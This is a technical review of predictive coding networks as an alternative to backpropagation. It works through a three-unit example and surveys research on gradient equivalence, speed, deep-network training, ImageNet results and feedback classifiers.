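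The weight changes are local, but step 3 needs connections of equal strength in both directions, as Rao and Ballard's model does. Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, consider this easier to arrange than in backpropagation. Both connections join the same two units, so a rule that multiplies the units' activities would change both connections by the same amount. If the weights also decayed slowly, any initial difference between them would disappear. However, researchers have also relaxed the requirement in backpropagation, for example by learning the backward weights separately, which reduces predictive coding's advantage.

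### A chain of three units

Suppose a chain has one input, one hidden and one output unit, and f leaves its input unchanged. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and the target output is 2. In the forward pass, the hidden activity is 1 and the output is 0.5, which is 1.5 too low.

Once the output is fixed at 2, the energy depends only on the hidden activity h:

E = ½[(h − 1)² + (2 − 0.5h)²]

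The sum of the squared errors is lowest where (h − 1) = 0.5(2 − 0.5h), which gives h = 1.6. With a step size of 0.4, h goes from 1 to 1.3, 1.45 and 1.525, halving the remaining distance each time. Once h settles at 1.6, the error is 0.6 at the hidden unit and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 at the output. The change in w₁ is proportional to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the change in w₂ is proportional to 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92.

Backpropagation uses the values from the forward pass. The output error is 1.5 and the hidden activity is 1, so w₂ changes in proportion to their product, 1.5. The error passed back to the hidden unit is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so w₁ changes in proportion to 0.75.

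Both methods pass the error back by multiplying it by w₂. Their updates differ because the PCN's hidden activity changed before its weights did, which reduced the output error from 1.5 to 1.2 and raised the activity that multiplies this error from 1 to 1.6. The two updates point about 9 degrees apart because the PCN changes w₂ by 3.2 times as much as w₁, while backpropagation changes it by twice as much.

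*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) uses a formula that accounts for the difference exactly. In a network with linear units and a single output, the energy after settling equals the ordinary squared-error loss divided by a number s that depends on the weights. For this chain, s = 1 + w₂² = 1.25. The loss is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, so the settled energy is 1.125/1.25 = 0.9.

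Dividing by 1.25 reduces backpropagation's two changes from 0.75 and 1.5 to 0.6 and 1.2. Increasing s also lowers the PCN's energy, which adds 0.72 to the change in w₂, for a total of 1.92. A larger w₂ increases the hidden unit's effect on the output, so a smaller change in the hidden unit can offset the same error.

### When do the two methods agree?

Whittington and Bogacz identified conditions under which a PCN's updates approach those of backpropagation. One is that the network already predicts nearly the right answer, so that fixing the output at that answer barely disturbs the hidden activities. If the right answer in the chain were 0.6 instead of 2, the PCN's changes would be 0.04 and 0.083, and backpropagation's would be 0.05 and 0.1. The PCN's changes would still be about a fifth smaller, but the ratio between them would be almost the same as in backpropagation.

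The other condition is a large output variance, which reduces the influence of the output error so that it hardly changes the hidden activity. With an output variance of 100, the hidden unit in the chain settles at 1.007. The weight changes become very small, but multiplying the learning rate by 100 brings them to 0.748 and 1.507, close to backpropagation's 0.75 and 1.5. Whittington and Bogacz consider learning from such tiny errors less biologically plausible. They also found the large variance unnecessary, because a network with equal variances learned to recognise handwritten digits about as well.

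*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the equivalence beyond simple layered networks. A computation graph breaks a calculation into elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, and records which results feed into which. Millidge and colleagues attached an error unit to every intermediate result. When the errors settled, each matched the derivative that backpropagation would compute at that point. They used this method to train a convolutional network on small photographs, a recurrent network to guess the national origin of names, and an LSTM to predict the next character in Shakespeare. All three performed about as well as the same networks trained with backpropagation.

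Some of these networks were less local than the basic algorithm. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so its update has to combine errors from the whole image. The recurrent networks had to store a whole sequence and then pass errors backward through time. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest solving the first by giving each image position its own filter.

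An exact match also requires a change to the inference phase: the network computes all its predictions in the forward pass and keeps them fixed while the activities change. Robert Rosenbaum calls this the fixed prediction assumption in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. In the chain, the output error stays at 1.5, so the hidden unit settles where h − 1 = 0.5 × 1.5, which gives an activity of 1.75 and an error of 0.75. If the update to w₂ uses the hidden activity from the forward pass, the updates are exactly those of backpropagation. But the network still predicts an output of 0.5, although a hidden activity of 1.75 should predict 0.875.

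Also in 2020, Yuhang Song and colleagues matched backpropagation's weight updates exactly by changing the weights at particular moments during the inference phase instead of at the end. In the chain, w₂ changes immediately, while the output error is 1.5. The hidden unit then takes one inference step with a step size of 1, which moves its activity from 1 to 1.75, and w₁ changes in proportion to the new error of 0.75, before further steps can make its update differ from backpropagation's.

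| Method | Hidden activity when w₁ changes | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| PCN with equal variances | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.92 |
| PCN with output variance 100 and a learning rate 100 times higher | 1.007 | 0.748 | 1.507 |
| PCN with fixed predictions | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| PCN with the schedule of Song and colleagues | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

### Do these conditions remove the point of predictive coding?

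The unmodified algorithm does not compute backpropagation's gradients, however long it runs. Rosenbaum explains that the settled errors would equal the true gradients if every activity also matched its prediction, but then every error would be zero and the network would have nothing to learn. In a five-layer convolutional network, the updates were close to the true gradients only in the last two layers and differed substantially in the first two, even after more than 100 steps of inference. The network still learned to recognise digits about as well as one trained by backpropagation, so a PCN does not need to match backpropagation's gradients to learn.

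The modified versions are more accurate, but they lose much of what made predictive coding distinctive. Rosenbaum proved that with fixed predictions and a step size of 1, a network with L layers computes the exact gradients in L steps. Each layer's error changes only once, and all the other calculations produce zeros. Without those calculations, the algorithm is ordinary backpropagation. Any neural circuit that could run this version of predictive coding could therefore run backpropagation, which makes it hard to argue that one is more biologically plausible than the other.

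Rosenbaum shows that under the fixed prediction assumption, the variances of the hidden layers have no effect on the weight changes once the activities have settled. Friston's precision weighting therefore also loses most of its purpose.

Zahid and colleagues make a related objection to the statistical interpretation. In standard predictive coding, hidden activities are estimates of uncertain causes. Raising the output variance and the learning rate together has the same effect on learning as shrinking all the hidden variances toward zero. This removes the uncertainty about the hidden causes, so there is nothing to infer.

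The fixed-prediction algorithm can be derived without reference to causes. Backpropagation's rule computes each layer's error from the next layer's. If each error instead moves gradually toward the value this rule gives, and an "activity" is defined as the forward-pass value plus this error, the result is the fixed-prediction update. The activities are therefore gradients added to constants, not estimates of what caused the input.

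Song and colleagues' schedule has a different drawback. Whittington and Bogacz had argued that a biologically plausible algorithm should need little external control, but this schedule requires each layer to update its weights at exactly the right moment. To do so, the layer would need either an outside timing signal or some way to detect the first error that reaches it.

As a network approaches backpropagation, it can lose the ability to predict well in both directions, as Whittington and Bogacz showed in a small experiment. One hidden unit learned to predict two noisy, related numbers. With equal variances, the network could estimate either number from the other fairly well. When they gave one number a much larger variance, the network became equivalent to ordinary linear regression. It was then best at predicting that number from the other, but worse at the reverse.

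### Is it faster?

Local updates have usually made learning slower on ordinary computers, though a gain in speed would make them useful even if their gradients were the same as backpropagation's. Millidge and colleagues needed 100 to 200 inference steps per update, and each step took about as much computation as a full backward pass. Rosenbaum's five-layer network took 8 seconds to train by backpropagation, 31 seconds by standard predictive coding and 29 seconds with fixed predictions. With a step size of 1 and five steps, it took 13 seconds. A larger network trained on small colour photographs took 58 seconds by backpropagation and 300 seconds by the fastest version of predictive coding.

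Better software could reduce this gap, because a PCN can update all its layers in parallel, but Zahid and colleagues prove that parallel updates do not remove the delay between layers. After a forward pass, every hidden error is zero. Setting the output to its target value creates an error there, and each inference step moves it back by one layer. In a network with ten layers of weights, the first hidden layer's error stays at zero until the ninth step. Zahid and colleagues conclude that the versions of predictive coding they examined can't be faster than backpropagation on the same problem.

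Millidge and colleagues argue that the comparison is different in a brain or on brain-like hardware, where every unit can respond continuously to its neighbours without waiting for a forward or backward sweep. But they doubt that a brain could use their algorithm directly, because 50 rounds of signals back and forth would take too long when an animal has to react quickly.

*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) describes a chip design with a separate processing core for each unit. Each core stores its own weights and communicates only with the cores it is connected to. With n units in each layer, the number of clock cycles per update is proportional to n. It would be proportional to n² if the connections were handled one at a time.

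The design does not show that predictive coding is faster than backpropagation in general. Modern processors also handle many connections at once, and Oh did not compare the design with a chip built to run backpropagation in parallel. An error still moves back only one layer per update, so the delay that Zahid and colleagues identified remains. The design uses incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights at every inference step and only approximates backpropagation's gradients. Oh tested learning in a software model on five small regression problems. If the design works at a larger scale, its main advantage may be that it avoids moving weights between memory and processor, which takes time and energy on ordinary hardware.

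### Networks much wider than they are deep

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz found a more natural way for predictive coding to agree with backpropagation, which depends on the network's shape and requires neither fixed predictions nor a special schedule. In the three-unit chain, the hidden unit absorbed a fifth of the output error by moving from 1 to 1.6. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the hidden layer absorbs almost none of the output error.

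As a network gets wider, more signals add up at each unit, so researchers have to choose how the starting weights, the signals and the learning rate should change with width. They call this choice a parameterisation. Innocenti and colleagues looked for parameterisations that, as width grows, keep the activities from vanishing or exploding at the start of training, keep the outputs changing at a stable rate during training, and keep the hidden features changing too. They proved that in linear networks, exactly the same parameterisations meet these requirements for predictive coding and backpropagation.

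In one of these, each of the N hidden units affects the output through a weight divided by N. If the undivided weights have an average square of 1, the squares of the divided weights add up to N × 1/N² = 1/N. The loss is therefore divided by s = 1 + 1/N. With 100 hidden units, s is 1.01, and the hidden layer absorbs about 1% of the output error. The hidden activities stay close to their forward-pass values, and the PCN's gradients approach those of backpropagation.

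Width alone is not enough, because common software such as PyTorch starts the output weights with an average square of about 1/N and does not divide them further. Their squares then add up to about 1 at any width, so s starts near 2 and the hidden layer absorbs about half the output error. Innocenti and colleagues also show that this initialization makes the outputs explode during training as the network gets wider, with either training method.

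In deep residual networks, where each layer adds a small change to the previous layer's activity, the relative difference between the gradients from predictive coding and backpropagation shrinks in proportion to L/N, the depth divided by the width. Doubling both leaves the difference about the same, and doubling only the width roughly halves it.

The proofs cover linear networks whose activities have fully settled, but experiments suggest that the result extends further. Innocenti and colleagues trained nonlinear residual networks, convolutional networks on ImageNet, and small transformers, and compared the directions of the two methods' gradients. In networks much wider than deep, the directions were almost identical as long as the activities appeared to have settled. However, the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 inference steps per update to settle. All the networks trained for only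 100 updates, so the experiments don't show whether the gradients would stay aligned through a full training run.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain how a brain could approximate backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues point out that the cortex has about six layers, while each neuron has 5,000 to 10,000 synapses. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) supports the theory that the brain uses some form of backpropagation, but describes it as still controversial.

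The result gives less reason to hope that predictive coding learns better than backpropagation. Innocenti's thesis reports that the energy of fully connected predictive coding networks (PCNs) can be easier to minimise than the ordinary loss. A network trained by backpropagation may get stuck for a long time near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but can still be reduced, and a PCN can leave some of these points much sooner. But this advantage appears in networks deeper than they are wide, and Innocenti and colleagues found that such training becomes unstable as width or depth grows. Where they could scale predictive coding stably, it computed nearly the same updates as backpropagation. They leave open whether some other parameterisation could be stable and still compute different updates from backpropagation.

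### What follows for the learned features?

To compare representations, researchers need to know what a PCN does without a target output. Whittington and Bogacz showed that if only the input is fixed, the network settles to the same activities as an ordinary forward pass. The output unit has no layer after it, so its activity changes until its error is zero. The last hidden layer then receives no error from the output, so its activities change until its error is also zero. The same happens in each earlier layer. Once every error is zero, every activity equals its prediction, which is the value a forward pass computes.

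In the chain, when the output is no longer clamped to 2, it returns to 0.5 and the hidden unit returns from 1.6 to 1. A trained PCN that predicts from image to label therefore gives the same answer as an ordinary network with the same weights, and it doesn't need an inference phase at test time. Any advantage in accuracy or robustness has to come from the weights. These conclusions don't apply to PCNs that predict from label to image.

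At test time, a predictive coding classifier receives only an image, so its error units decay to zero as the network settles, however strange the image is. PredNet's error units, by contrast, produce a burst of activity when an object unexpectedly appears. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes the same decay in a network that receives only an input.

Even during training, a large prediction error does not necessarily indicate surprise. Rosenbaum gave a large image-recognition network, already trained by backpropagation, a photograph of a triceratops with the correct label, and computed the errors that predictive coding would produce. The errors were largest on the triceratops, which was the least surprising part of the picture given the label. They behaved like gradients, which are large wherever a small change in activity would strongly affect the loss. A wrong label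 produced much larger errors overall, so the usual interpretation of errors as surprise is partly right. Rosenbaum tried only a few images.

Suppose two networks start with the same weights and receive the same examples in the same order. If one learns by backpropagation and the other by a version of predictive coding with identical gradients, they have the same weights after every update. A classifier's features at test time depend only on its weights and the input, so the two networks' features are also identical, and no linear readout, adversarial attack or comparison with brain recordings could tell the networks apart. In practice, rounding errors cause small differences, but Rosenbaum found differences of this size even between two runs of the same algorithm.

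If predictive coding's weight updates only approximately match backpropagation's, the two methods may still learn different features, because small differences can accumulate over thousands of updates. In very wide networks, the features should be similar, but nobody has shown this by comparing them after full training. A useful baseline for that comparison would be the difference between two backpropagation networks with different random starting weights, since those also learn somewhat different features.

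Where the gradients clearly disagree, the two methods can learn different features and still produce the same outputs. If the chain continues to train in very small steps until its output is 2, backpropagation ends with weights of about 1.55 and 1.29, and the PCN with about 1.49 and 1.34. The hidden activity for the same input is therefore about 1.55 with backpropagation and 1.49 in the PCN. The PCN relies a little more on its second weight because its updates favoured that weight while the output error was large. This example gives no reason to consider either representation better. If predictive coding does improve a classifier's features, the effect is most likely to appear in narrow or deep networks that keep updating their predictions as they settle.

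## How well do networks trained by local prediction errors perform?

A predictive coding network (PCN) learns differently from backpropagation only if its activities change noticeably before its weights do. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that this early change, which they named prospective configuration, improves learning. During training, the network first settles into activities that fit the right answer, then changes its weights to make those activities easier to reach next time. Backpropagation calculates the effect of each weight as if all the others stayed fixed, so its combined changes can worsen outputs that were already right.

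*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small linear network. One input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs, and every weight is 1. For an input of 1, both outputs are 1. The targets are −1 and 1, so only the first output is wrong. Backpropagation lowers both the weight to the first output and the weight from the input to the hidden unit. Both outputs depend on the hidden unit, so a very small update lowers the second output by half as much as the first.

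In a PCN, the hidden unit settles at 1/3. The errors are then −2/3 at the hidden unit, −4/3 at the first output and +2/3 at the second. The positive error raises the weight to the second output, which partly offsets the fall in the shared weight. The second output now falls only 0.4 times as much as the first. Oliviers and colleagues call this unwanted change interference. They measure it with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the desired and actual changes in the outputs, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In this example it is 0.89 for backpropagation and 0.93 for predictive coding.

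Less interference should matter most when a network cannot revisit its earlier examples. Song and colleagues found that predictive coding did better than backpropagation on small datasets, in online learning (where the weights change after every example) and in continual learning (where new material can overwrite old). However, Oliviers and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from small models, and Innocenti writes that researchers have not consistently observed the advantages.

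### When does settling first help most?

For a linear network learning from one example, Oliviers and colleagues worked out how a small update changes the outputs. If r is the output error, the changes are proportional to

Backpropagation: Σₗ aₗMₗr

Predictive coding: Σₗ bₗMₗS⁻¹r, where S = Σₗ Mₗ

The sums run over the layers of weights. Each matrix Mₗ depends on the weights above layer l, and the numbers aₗ and bₗ depend on the activity feeding that layer. Under backpropagation, the matrices can turn the change in the outputs away from r, but predictive coding counteracts them with S⁻¹. If all the bₗ are equal, the matrices cancel completely and the outputs move straight toward their targets.

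In the small network, b is 1 for the first layer of weights and 1/3 for the second, so the cancellation is incomplete. Tripling the second layer's learning rate completes it, and the second output then doesn't change. Oliviers and colleagues prove that learning rates chosen this way give perfect alignment in any linear PCN that learns from a single example. The equivalent correction changes nothing for backpropagation here, because both of its values are already 1.

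The analysis predicts that predictive coding has the largest advantage where backpropagation causes the most interference, which is in deep networks, narrow networks, and networks whose earlier training left weights that amplify some directions and suppress others. But the activities also need to stay about the same size from layer to layer. With PyTorch's default initial weights, they shrink with depth, and predictive coding's alignment became markedly worse in deeper networks.

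Predictive coding's advantage lasted beyond a single update. Oliviers and colleagues trained linear networks with 20 units per layer to learn a random linear mapping, and tried 100 learning rates for each method. Predictive coding learned from fewer examples, and the difference was clearest in networks with eight hidden layers and starting weights that preserved the size of the activities. They report similar benefits on three sets of photographs.

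Natural-gradient methods, which rescale backpropagation's updates, already guarantee perfect alignment, so predictive coding's advantage is only over plain backpropagation. Learning from fewer examples can also take more computation, since a PCN's activities have to settle each time it processes an example. The most serious problem is that ordinary PCNs train worst when they are deep and narrow, which is where the theory predicts the largest advantage. The theory assumes that the activities have settled, and in a deep network they often haven't.

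### Where accuracy falls

Luca Pinchetti and colleagues set the standard tests for PCNs in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple* (ICLR 2025). According to Seely and Gould's summary in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), PCNs matched backpropagation on small and medium-sized image classification tasks but did substantially worse when the networks were deeper.

The benchmark tested convolutional networks on datasets up to Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 categories. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) lists their error rate, equivalent to 41% accuracy. It also describes a change to training that had significantly improved the benchmark's results. The network moves its output only a small part of the way toward the right answer, instead of fixing it there.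 For some randomly chosen examples, it moves the output away from the answer and reverses the weight change.

In *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks*, Li (2026) trained fully connected networks with 20 layers of 500 units, allowing 30 inference steps per update. Standard predictive coding made non-trivial changes to only 4 of the 20 layers, and the early layers mostly passed the input along.

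The predictive coding network (PCN) nearly matched backpropagation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 96.9% accuracy against 97.7%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, where the PCN reached 41.7% and backpropagation 51.0%. Li points out that a linear model can already separate the MNIST digits fairly well, so a network can score highly on them without learning much in its early layers. High accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a deep PCN has learned a useful representation.

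### Why the error fades with depth

Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, distinguish two ways the learning signal decays. One occurs while the network is settling. The output error moves back one layer per inference step and is multiplied by the step size each time. Suppose every weight is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the output error is 1. The last hidden unit moves by 0.1 in the first step, and the one before it by 0.01 in the second. A unit eight layers back moves by 10⁻⁸ when the signal first arrives. If its activity is about 1, that change is lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

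Later steps strengthen the signal only slowly. Seely and Gould show that it spreads through the layers like heat through a metal bar, so reaching twice as far takes about four times as many steps. Innocenti found that the settling problem gets harder with width, training time and especially depth.

The other kind of decay remains even after the network has settled. The error in each layer is then the error in the next layer multiplied by the connections between them. If each layer shrinks the error to 80% of its size, about 1% is left after 20 layers, and if each layer enlarges it by 20%, it grows 38-fold. Backpropagation has the same problem, and the same remedies help, such as choosing the starting weights carefully. The slow settling is specific to predictive coding, and most of the recent work is on fixing it.

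### Getting the error to the early layers

One approach is ePC, which Cédric Goemaere and colleagues introduced in 2025. The network adjusts its errors directly, rather than its activities, and computes each activity as the prediction plus the error. The energy has the same minimum, but changing an early error immediately changes every later activity, so the signal doesn't have to pass slowly back through the layers. Kerjan and colleagues report that this makes simulations more than 100 times faster. Mohammadi and Ororbia object that the adjustments need information from outside the neighbouring layers, so ePC loses the locality that made predictive coding attractive.

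Innocenti's μPC, also from 2025, instead rescales the signals in a residual network to suit its depth and width. In a linear residual network with 128 layers, if each layer added a change as large as the activity itself, the average squared activity would double at every layer and grow by a factor of 2¹²⁸. Dividing the squared size of each change by the number of layers limits the total growth to a factor of about 2.7. With this scaling, Innocenti trained networks of more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks with little tuning.

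Mohammadi and Ororbia doubt that all those layers were learning. In a 64-layer μPC network, the error needed thousands of inference steps to reach the early layers. A residual network also carries a copy of its input past every layer, so the last few layers could do most of the learning. Their own networks have no such shortcuts, so the input has to pass through every layer. Mohammadi and Ororbia added direct connections that carry the output error to selected hidden layers at every inference step. Networks of up to 128 layers then learned to classify the digits in MNIST and the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, and their accuracy depended little on depth. Without the direct connections, accuracy stayed at chance.

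Chang Qi and colleagues (ICML 2026) varied the size of the inference steps over time and used a different objective to calculate the weight changes. Their largest test was on a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet, where Kerjan and colleagues report 55% accuracy for the method, 14 points above the original benchmark.

Li divided the 20 layers into four blocks of five and let the activities at the boundaries between blocks settle before those inside. All 20 layers then received non-trivial updates, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.7% to 51.4%, about the same as with backpropagation. The representations also changed more during training. But the boundary step requires derivatives through a whole block, so it is less local than ordinary predictive coding.

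Seely and Gould's method, PC-ALM, gives each layer a memory that adds up its past errors and feeds them back into its activity. In the three-unit chain used to compare learning rules, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a target of 2, the hidden activity moves away from its forward-pass value of 1 and then returns to it. The memory settles at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is the hidden error that backpropagation computes. The signal also travels at a steady speed, so about 256 steps are enough for 128 layers. At that depth, PC-ALM matched backpropagation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, it did better than ordinary predictive coding on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but worse than backpropagation.

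But PC-ALM loses prospective configuration, because the activities return to their starting values. Seely and Gould found a compromise by letting the memory leak. With a moderate leak, the updates stayed close to backpropagation's and kept much of predictive coding's better target alignment. They measured this only in untrained networks.

### Changing the wiring

All these methods keep the layers in a chain. In *SpatialPC*, Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026) instead arrange groups of units on a grid. A path winds through the whole grid, and extra links join neighbouring groups. In a 16 by 16 grid, the longest path has 255 links, but no group is more than 18 links from the output. In their largest layout, with 65,536 groups, the greatest distance to the output is 258 links. They prove that no local learning rule can do fundamentally better on a flat surface with only short connections, because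 the number of steps must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of groups.

After 20 passes through the training data, the 16 by 16 network reached 97.64% on MNIST and 88.10% on Fashion-MNIST. A 128-layer chain trained by backpropagation reached 97.55% and 88.03%. But the 16 by 16 network ran for only 32 steps per image, and a signal crosses one link per step, so no computation used the whole 255-link path. Prada and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network is effectively much shallower than its wiring allows.

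SpatialPC is also not strictly a PCN, because its activities never settle toward a target. Instead, a separate signal retraces the 32 steps and computes exact derivatives, which is backpropagation carried out through local messages. Prada and colleagues suggest running ordinary predictive coding on the same grid, which would test how much the wiring itself helps.

### Deep networks on easy data

Prada and colleagues also compared several methods on MNIST after a single pass through the training data, using chains of 128 layers with 128 units each. Standard predictive coding stayed at chance, with 9.9%. The table includes two other results from that test. The deepest networks have handled the easiest data:

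| Method | Size of network | Data | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μPC | 128 layers | MNIST, one pass | 84.1% | 93.4% |
| PC-ALM | 128 layers | MNIST, one pass | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| SpatialPC | 256 groups on a grid | MNIST | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Li's boundary-first method | 20 layers | CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Kerjan and colleagues' network | 10 layers | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |

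Li's network reached about 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is poor for any modern network, but it used fully connected layers and trained for only five passes through the data. Kerjan and colleagues' five-layer convolutional PCN reached 92.2% on the same dataset, so architecture mattered far more than Li's 15 extra layers.

### Reaching ImageNet

Kerjan and colleagues were the first to train a PCN on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images of 224 by 224 pixels in 1,000 categories. Their ten-layer network follows the design of VGG, a family of plain convolutional networks. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 86.8% of test images, compared with 87.8% for the same network trained by backpropagation and 84.7% for AlexNet, the supervised network that made deep learning famous in 2012. Adding skip connections to the PCN made almost no difference.

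The network learned by equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017. Training pulls the output weakly toward the right answer instead of fixing it there, lets the activities settle, and divides the resulting weight changes by the strength of the pull. In the three-unit chain, a pull of strength 0.01 gives changes of 0.741 and 1.492, compared with backpropagation's 0.75 and 1.5. A push of the same strength away from the answer gives 0.759 and 1.507. Averaging the pull and push results cancels most of the error, giving 0.7501 and 1.5000.

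The weak pull also lets researchers choose how to measure the output error. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Kerjan and colleagues got much better results with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with an output fixed partway toward the answer. On the easier CIFAR-100, the methods performed about equally well. Differences between learning rules, like those between depths, may therefore not show up on a small dataset.

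The ImageNet result is an advance for local learning, but it doesn't support prospective configuration. Such a weak pull hardly changes the activities, and the method works because its updates approach those of backpropagation. The learned features are therefore probably much the same as backpropagation's, although Kerjan and colleagues compared only accuracy. PC-ALM succeeds in a similar way. Li's method is a partial exception, since its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same as backpropagation's even though its updates remained clearly different.

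### What it costs

Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, compare the computation required by backpropagation and predictive coding by counting the matrix multiplications that must run one after another. Backpropagation needs 2L − 1 of them per update for a network with L layers of weights. Predictive coding needs 2T, where T is the number of inference steps, and researchers typically use about five steps per layer. A ten-layer network therefore needs 19 sequential multiplications per update with backpropagation and about 100 with predictive coding.

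Even this count favours predictive coding, because it assumes all the layers compute at the same time, which present hardware and software don't do efficiently. If the layers are processed one at a time, a network that needs a number of steps proportional to its depth takes time proportional to the square of its depth.

Pinchetti and colleagues reduce the number of steps by choosing better starting activities. They use a forward pass for the earlier layers and start the later ones from the average settled activities of previous examples with the same label, so many layers have some error from the beginning. This cut the number of steps by up to a factor of five. The method works only during training, when the label is known, and its simplest version assumes a limited number of categories with equal numbers of examples.

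The other remedies have drawbacks too. PC-ALM doubles the memory needed for activities. SpatialPC does 32 times the arithmetic of a single pass through its grid, but reduces the waiting time between distant parts of the network. Equilibrium propagation needs the activities to settle twice per update, once for the pull and once for the push. Using only one of the two, chosen at random, roughly halves the training time, but it lowered Kerjan and colleagues' top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 86.8% to 86.0%.

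Special hardware could make these computing demands less important. Innocenti concludes that predictive coding will need both hardware designed for it and more expressive architectures to compete with backpropagation at scale. Kerjan and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiments on ordinary graphics processors and consider it unclear whether a physical device could run PCNs efficiently. Oh developed the one-core-per-unit chip design into a physical layout that passed its design checks. However, Oh tested the software model of the chip on the same inputs used to train it, so the results don't show whether it could handle new ones.

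## Does predictive feedback make image classifiers more robust?

After training, a predictive coding classifier of the kind described above gives the same answer as an ordinary forward pass, so feedback can't help it classify a difficult image. Other networks learn by backpropagation but use feedback at test time. They first classify the image, use the result to predict the activity of their lower layers, correct their activities and then classify the image again. Feedback might help most with noisy images, because the higher layers could fill in what the noise hides.

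### Accuracy on clean pictures

Wen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Predictive Coding Network for Object Recognition*, started from plain convolutional networks similar to VGG. A forward pass sets the first activities, and the network then runs up to six cycles, each with a downward and an upward pass. On the way down, each layer moves toward the prediction p from the layer above:

r ← ReLU((1 − b)r + bp)

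On the way up, each layer adds a filtered version of the error e in the layer below:

r ← ReLU(r + a·Conv(e))

The numbers a and b set the sizes of these changes. The network learns them along with its weights by backpropagating the classification error through all the cycles. Wen and colleagues call the result a PCN, but it is not a PCN in the sense used here because it has no local learning rule.

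*Deep Predictive Coding Network with Local Recurrent Processing for Object Recognition* (Han, Wen and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, changed the order of the calculations so that each pair of neighbouring layers completes all its cycles before the next layer starts. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

| Network | Cycles | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
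|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, feedforward | 0 | 2.33 | 62.1% |
| Wen and colleagues, same weights up and down | 6 | 2.33 | 69.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, separate weights | 6 | 4.65 | 72.6% |
| Han and colleagues, smaller feedforward | 0 | 2.59 | 74.4% |
| Han and colleagues, larger feedforward | 0 | 5.21 | 74.7% |
| Han and colleagues, smaller with feedback | 1 | 4.91 | 76.0% |
| Han and colleagues, smaller with feedback | 2 | 4.91 | 77.1% |
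| Han and colleagues, smaller with feedback | 5 | 4.91 | 77.6% |

Extra weights do not explain these gains. The second network in the table has no more weights than the first, and Han and colleagues' smaller network with feedback beat their larger feedforward network, which has slightly more weights. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.9% without feedback to 74.6% with three cycles and 74.7% with five, but the network with feedback had nearly twice as many weights as the one without.

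Extra computation could still explain the gains. Wen and colleagues estimate that six cycles take about 12 times as much computation as one forward pass, and neither paper matched the feedforward and feedback networks for computation. Han and colleagues list a 100-layer feedforward network, DenseNet, that reached 77.7% on CIFAR-100 with 0.8 million weights, so a small network can reach this accuracy without feedback.

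A more basic problem with Wen and colleagues' result is that most of the feedback network's advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) reran the published code and raised the feedforward network's accuracy from about 60% to 70% with small changes to the learning rate schedule. Adding a normalisation step after each layer raised it to an average of 72% over six runs, about the same as the network with feedback, which did not improve in the same way.

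Choksi and colleagues also found that the network did not refine its answer in the way the theory suggests. Its accuracy was at chance in the early cycles and became good only in the last few. Wen and colleagues had reported improvement with more cycles, but they were comparing seven separately trained networks, each tested only after the number of cycles it was trained for. The total reconstruction error grew over the cycles, although the cycles should reduce it. Training rewarded only the final classification, so nothing required the intermediate activities to be good guesses or good predictions.

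Han and colleagues' network matched the theory more closely, since its prediction errors fell over the cycles in every layer except the top one. But both groups tested only clean images, so their results measure accuracy, not robustness.

### Adding feedback to a finished classifier

Choksi and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what feedback does. They took two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and froze their weights. They then added feedback connections between successive blocks of layers and trained only these, without labels, to reconstruct each block's activity from the block above. Before the first feedback cycle, each new network gives the same answers as the original. Because the forward weights are identical, any later change in accuracy must come from the feedback at test time.

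In each cycle, the activity e of a block changes according to

eₙ(t+1) = βF + λd + (1 − β − λ)eₙ(t) − αg

F is the feedforward drive, the activity the block would compute from the current activity below it. The prediction from the block above is d, and the third term is a memory of the block's own previous activity. In the last term, g is the derivative of the reconstruction error in the block below, so subtracting it changes the activity to better predict that block. The first experiments used β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

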